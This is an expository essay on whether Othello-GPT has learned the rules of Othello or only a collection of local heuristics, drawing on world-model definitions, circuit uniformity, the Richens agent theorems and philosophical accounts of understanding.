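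## Does a complete set of local heuristics count as the rule?

The argument over the orbit networks was partly about what counts as a law, since a network that fits ellipses follows a general procedure without computing forces. Othello-GPT raises a similar question. Suppose researchers traced every neuron and attention head and found only local heuristics, which together gave the correct flips and legal moves on every board. Some people would say the network had learned the rules of Othello, and others would say it had learned a substitute. They could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about this, because they mean different things by "learning a rule" and "world model".

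### Recovering a rule from correct predictions

The simplest standard is correct behaviour. If a program predicts exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence, its predictions determine how the state changes, whatever happens inside the program.

For example, a piece starts on square 1 of a four-square corridor and moves one square left (L) or right (R), but it can't leave the corridor.

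| Square | Legal moves | Next square after L | Next square after R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | – | 2 |
| 2 | L, R | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | L, R | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | L | 3 | – |

Suppose we can see only the program's list of legal moves after each sequence. The list is the same after R and RR, but two more moves to the right are legal after R but not after RR, so these sequences must lead to different states. The same continuations are legal after R and RRL, so we can treat them as leading to the same state. Sorting every sequence this way gives four groups. To find the update rule, we take a sequence from one group, add a move, and note which group the longer sequence belongs to. This reproduces the table, except for the names of the squares.

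The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with finitely many states, shows that these groups are the states of the smallest system with the same behaviour. Vafa and colleagues based their 2024 tests on this theorem. They also prove that a model accepts exactly the right continuations, of every length, if and only if it always predicts exactly the right next tokens. This is because a sequence is legal when each of its moves is legal in turn.

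Othello has finitely many states, so perfect predictions of legal moves would determine the update rule U as well as the legality rule V, except for differences between states that allow the same future moves. If the piece in the corridor changed colour whenever it reached square 4, for example, the predictions would never reveal its colour. In Othello, reversing every disc's colour and whose turn it is leaves all the legal continuations the same, so legal moves can at most determine which discs are "mine" and "yours". They also don't determine which discs flip on a move that fills the board, because no moves follow it, though those flips may decide who wins.

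This is a serious argument for judging networks by their behaviour. Anyone with access to the program could reconstruct the game from it, and no test of its predictions could distinguish it from a program that applied U and V directly. But by the same argument, a table of every possible game contains the rules. Li and colleagues (2025) reject this conclusion and point out that people often look inside a network to find out whether it will keep performing well beyond the cases tested.

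### Near-perfect predictions and finite tests

The proof requires perfect predictions after every sequence, and no trained network meets this condition. Othello-GPT gives every move a nonzero probability, so it accepts every sequence unless researchers set a threshold.

A small error rate also doesn't mean that a network has nearly recovered the rules. In Vafa and colleagues' simplified Connect 4, for example, two boards can have the same legal next moves and share about 8.8 × 10²⁷ legal sequences of 29 moves. Some four-move sequences are legal on only one of these boards, but a random test could easily miss them.

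The Manhattan taxi network shows the same problem in practice. It failed the compression test for half the states, but passed it completely when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn. The street map they drew from the network's routes also contained streets that could not exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so two systems can make mistakes equally often and still differ greatly in how well they reflect the streets.

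The synthetic version of Othello-GPT did very well on the same tests, but the tests cover only a sample of games. Vafa and colleagues ran each test 1,000 times, with 30 continuations per sequence. To find different routes to the same board, they used boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Two random games hardly ever reach the same board after about the tenth move, so nearly all the boards must come from openings. But the continuations run to the end of the game, so the test also covers later boards.

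Even perfect predictions on legal games would determine the rules only for boards that legal play can reach. U and V also apply to impossible boards, where two programs that agree on every legal game could still disagree. The board-editing experiments test the network on these boards, which tests on legal games cannot do. They show that its output usually matches V there, but there is no comparable evidence for U.

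### Rules that extend to new cases

Many people expect a rule to do more than give the right answers in familiar cases. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, collects several definitions of a world model. She concludes that it should capture something causal and abstract about the world, be relevant to the system's tasks, and not take too much work to use.

She also describes a ranking of models by Jacob Andreas, a researcher at MIT, according to the questions they can answer. Her illustrations come from the solar system:

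- A look-up table gives memorised answers to a fixed set of questions.
- A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun.
- An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow.
- A simulator can also work out what would happen if the Sun were 5% heavier.

Othello-GPT does more than a map, since the board that a probe decodes changes correctly when someone adds a legal move. It also has part of what a simulator needs, because its predictions respond correctly to edited boards. But nobody has shown that it can continue a game from an edited board.

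In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell applies her standard to Othello-GPT. The original nonlinear probes did not convince her, but she changed her mind after the linear ones appeared and she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove the result. She accepts that the network uses its representation of the board. Lin and colleagues' work on heuristics had not been peer reviewed, as far as she knew, but if it is right, she argues, the representation is more like Ptolemy's model of the planets, which predicted their positions with circles moving on circles, than like an orrery. The network's heuristics predict well, but they are hard to use for other questions and would not adapt easily to a 10×10 board.

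The comparison with astronomy is imperfect because an orrery has separate gears for each planet and works for only one solar system, while Ptolemy used much the same construction for every planet. The 10×10 board better illustrates what Mitchell wants from a rule.

Lin and colleagues ask whether the network uses an algorithm with a short description or a large collection of separate heuristics. V has a short description, a program of a few lines that tests all eight directions from every empty square.

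The alternative to the short program is the list of 1,036 patterns that make a move legal on the 8×8 board. Counted the same way, an N×N board has (N − 1)(N − 2)(10N − 6)/3 patterns, which is 2,256 when N is 10. If the larger board is the old one with a border added, the old list still works for the old squares but misses 1,220 patterns, or 54% of the total. The short program needs only the new board size to handle the larger board.

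The main advantage of a compact rule is that someone who knows it can handle squares and boards they have never seen, while a list of heuristics covers only the cases learned in training. That limit would explain why a network might do well on its original task and badly on a related one. Mitchell suggests that people form abstract models partly because their memory and processing speed are limited, and that similar constraints might push machines to do the same.

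### When every square needs its own check

The distinction between a list and a rule may be less meaningful in a network that handles only one board size. In a discussion of Lin and colleagues' results, one reader pointed out that a general test for legal moves would still have to be repeated for every square. It isn't clear that this repetition would use fewer of the network's resources than a separate set of conditions for each square.

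The design of Othello-GPT supports this objection. Each MLP neuron computes one value per move, but the network must evaluate as many as 60 squares at once. It therefore needs separate neurons for C1 and D1, even if they perform the same check. A network doing modular addition is different because it has to add only one pair of numbers at a time.

The attention heads are a partial exception. A head applies the same weights to every earlier move, and most of those moves placed a disc on a different square. Heads can therefore reuse a procedure across different squares, which may be why colour copying looked more general than the neurons did.

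Another reader compared the network to an ordinary program that checks legal moves with a few nested loops. The processor running it performs a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine performed all the checks at once, they would no longer even have an order, and someone who saw only the machine could mistake them for unrelated computations.

A circuit for adding binary numbers is a more exact example. Position *i* receives a carry if some lower position *j* has a 1 in both numbers and every position between them has a 1 in at least one. This resembles a run of discs in Othello, which also needs a particular disc at one end and an unbroken line leading to it. To add numbers of any length in a fixed number of steps, the circuit uses a separate check for each pair of positions, which makes 36 checks for eight-digit numbers. Each check works only for its own pair, yet it would be odd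 to describe the circuit as just 36 heuristics about carrying.

### Can a short program generate the heuristics?

Researchers who study circuits can describe what the 36 checks have in common. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so a complete method of addition needs a different circuit for each size. It would be strange to call these circuits one algorithm if they were unrelated. Researchers therefore call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can generate the circuit for any size. On this view, the algorithm is the generating program, and the many local checks are one way of carrying it out.

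The list of Othello patterns passes this test. A short program can write down the pattern for every square, direction and length of run. A network with one accurate neuron for each pattern would contain the rule V, laid out in parallel. The same list would also provide U, because each pattern identifies the discs that flip when someone plays on its square.

This test is too lenient if it considers only the length of the generating program. A short program can also generate the table of every possible game by playing through them all. The pattern list grows roughly as the cube of the board's width, while the table soon becomes too large for any physical system to store. A reasonable standard would therefore require both a short generating program and a circuit of modest size.

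| | Table of every game | Complete list of patterns | Eight-direction program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right legal moves on 8×8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A short program can generate it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its size stays modest as boards grow | No | Yes | Yes |
| It works on a larger board without new entries | No | No | Yes |

The short program must also generate the network's *circuit*, not just its outputs. V has a short description however a network computes it, so a test based only on outputs would return to the behavioural standard. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), a theoretical paper, relates the learning of world models to a bias towards low complexity, the training task and the architecture. The same caution applies to it, because even if training favours a simple function, the network may still compute that function in a complicated way.

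Othello-GPT's circuit is less orderly than the list. Its pattern neurons miss some patterns, cover others in groups and sometimes lower the scores of legal moves. A program that generated this arrangement would be longer than one that generated the list, but nobody has tried to measure the difference. Researchers could start by checking whether the neurons for one square look like shifted copies of those for another.

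The difficulty is greater for U, because the flipping neuron L1N421 is not an instance of the rule. A pattern neuron detects a real case of a flanked line, but L1N421 sometimes fires when nothing in its column flips, and other neurons have to correct for it. A program that generated the whole collection would have to generate these mistakes and corrections too. So we would have good reason to count a complete set of accurate pattern neurons as V, but a set of neurons like L1N421 might predict every flip correctly without resembling U in any simple way.

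### Larger boards and shared weights

Mitchell's example of a 10×10 board suggests an experiment, but Othello-GPT can't be tested this way directly because it has no tokens for the new squares. A new token would be an arbitrary number that doesn't indicate where its square is. A person who knew the rules but received only such numbers would also fail at first.

A fairer test would add the tokens and measure how many games the network needs to learn them. If its existing mechanism applies to lines in general, it might need only enough games to learn where the new squares are on the board. If it has to build a new heuristic for each of the 1,220 extra patterns, it should need many examples of each, and rare patterns should take longest. Slow learning could also mean that the new squares' positions were hard to learn, so the experiment would need a probe to track when the network learns them.

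Training a network that shares weights between squares would test whether Othello-GPT's heuristics result from its architecture. One suggestion is to give a picture of the board to a vision transformer, which processes images in small patches, with one patch per square. Each square would then have its own place in the sequence, and the same MLP would process all of them, so the network would need to store a check for legality only once. Another reader guessed that this network would learn an exact algorithm, since Othello-GPT's main difficulty is working out the board in only eight layers.

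Giving the network a picture of the board would test only V. To test U as well, researchers could supply a "video" that shows where each move was played but not which discs flipped. They would also have to decide how to indicate each patch's position. If the network learned a separate label for each square, it could develop either a shared check or checks tied to particular squares. If it still developed separate heuristics, Othello-GPT's architecture would be a less likely explanation for them. A shared check would be less surprising, because shared weights make reuse easy.

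### World models that contain only the state

Some researchers avoid the dispute about rules by using "world model" to mean only a representation of the state. Chawla and colleagues define it as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. They write that recent work has converged on this definition and that it resolves part of the disagreement about whether networks learn world models.

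Li and colleagues give a more formal version. Let *w* be the true situation, α(w) the data that the network receives, f₁ the network's computation up to some layer, and g a simple probe. The network contains a world model at that layer if

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simple description of the situation. In Othello, α(w) is the list of moves and φ(w) is the board. Nothing in the equation refers to the effect of a move.

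To exclude trivial cases, they require that the model is not already available in the input. They also call it "emergent" only if no equally simple function could recover it from the network's *output*. The board meets this second condition because a weighted sum over the list of legal moves can't recover every disc. The legality of the next move fails it, since it can be read almost directly from the output.

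Li and colleagues also call a world model "causally complete" if it fully determines the network's output. Othello-GPT's probably isn't, because the network seems to have ways of finding legal moves late in the game without using the whole board. Li and colleagues accept that a network can combine a world model with brittle heuristics, and they cite the Othello experiments as an example.

One could extend the definition to U by requiring a function T inside the network that turns the activations z for one board into those for the next:

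g(T(z, move)) = U(g(z), move)

But a network that combines several moves before applying them would fail this condition even if every board it produced was correct. A definition that includes actions therefore has to allow more than one way of computing the next state.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the purpose of a world model is to predict the effects of actions. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a large network to learn a compressed representation of a game's environment and how it changes over time, then trained a much smaller controller to act with the network's help. A 2026 survey, also called *World Models*, defines the term as a predictive model of how an environment evolves and how an agent's actions affect that evolution. The model has to capture what is useful for prediction and control, but it doesn't have to reproduce the world in detail.

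Neither definition implies the other. Li and colleagues note that a network can predict an environment well without containing a decodable state in their sense. Othello-GPT has a decodable state but no known component that takes a board and a move and returns the next board.

The convergence Chawla and colleagues describe is therefore limited to part of the field. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together in its list of what people now call world models. The state-only definition is reasonable for studying how a network encodes a board. It settles whether Othello-GPT has a world model by weakening the claim, and leaves open whether the network represents the rules.

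### When competent behaviour requires a transition model

Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem supposedly proves that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, but the "model" is only a fixed choice of action for each state, which could be the same action every time. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can achieve many different goals in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

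Their agent observes the full state of its environment and receives a goal, which may consist of up to n steps in sequence. Its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show how to estimate the environment's transition probabilities (the chance P that an action in one state leads to another) from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

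The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a light 30% of the time. The agent must aim either for the light to come on at most k times in 100 pulls or for it to come on more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. As we raise k, its choice switches near k = 30, which lets us estimate the probability. For n = 100 pulls and a perfect agent, the formula limits the error to about 0.065. If the agent is only half as successful as possible, the limit rises only to about 0.092.

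Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the average error fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

A second theorem gives the opposite result for agents that are good only at goals they can achieve with their next action. Such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a transition model only when its goals take several steps.

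The theorems don't apply to Othello-GPT, which pursues no goals. Othello also violates their assumption that an agent can reach any state from any other, because a filled square never becomes empty. But the comparison shows why Othello-GPT's input matters. If a network received the board and predicted the legal moves perfectly, its behaviour would determine V and reveal nothing about U. Othello-GPT receives only the moves, so it can't keep predicting correctly unless its computation reflects the flips. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the argument to agents that don't observe the full state.

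Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes only that the agent's policy encodes a transition model. It doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan, or show how the agent stores it. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem. The result therefore strengthens the behavioural standard, but it can't be used to distinguish a general rule from a set of heuristics.

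They also criticise the use of interventions as evidence for world models. To count as having a model, a network must change its behaviour sensibly when its representation is edited. They argue that assuming it will do so comes close to assuming a causal model from the start. The objection is weaker for Othello-GPT, because researchers measured whether its predictions changed correctly rather than assuming they would.

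### Understanding as a matter of degree

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether networks understand anything. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sceptical position that compares language models to "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block proposed in 1981. Blockhead appears intelligent but looks up its replies in an enormous table. More moderate sceptics allow that language models use complex heuristics, but say that these rely on shallow correlations rather than the underlying structure.

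Othello-GPT fits neither description neatly. Its clock neurons may exploit a shallow correlation between the move number and the legal squares, but its best pattern neurons, though local, respond to exactly the structure that makes a move legal.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives an account of understanding that allows for such intermediate cases. In this account, a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is reliably connected to the target and supports good predictions. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Freeborn counts a regularity as real if it has a description that is shorter than a full list of the data and predicts better than chance. Understanding comes in degrees, depending on how compactly the model captures the target and how widely its predictions hold.

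By this measure, about a thousand patterns are a huge compression. They are much longer than the eight-direction program, but they replace a list of legal moves for more boards than anyone could write down. Someone who accepts Freeborn's account can therefore say that a complete set of pattern neurons would understand V to a considerable degree, without deciding whether the set is "really" the rule.

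Freeborn argues that deep learning systems typically have a *fractured* understanding. Their competence is spread over fragments that work locally, with few reusable principles to unify them, and their internal representations often don't match the natural variables of the target. The description of fragmented competence fits what researchers have found of Othello-GPT's rules quite well. However, the model's representation of the state does match the natural variables, because "mine", "yours" and "empty" are the ones a person would choose to state the rules of the game.
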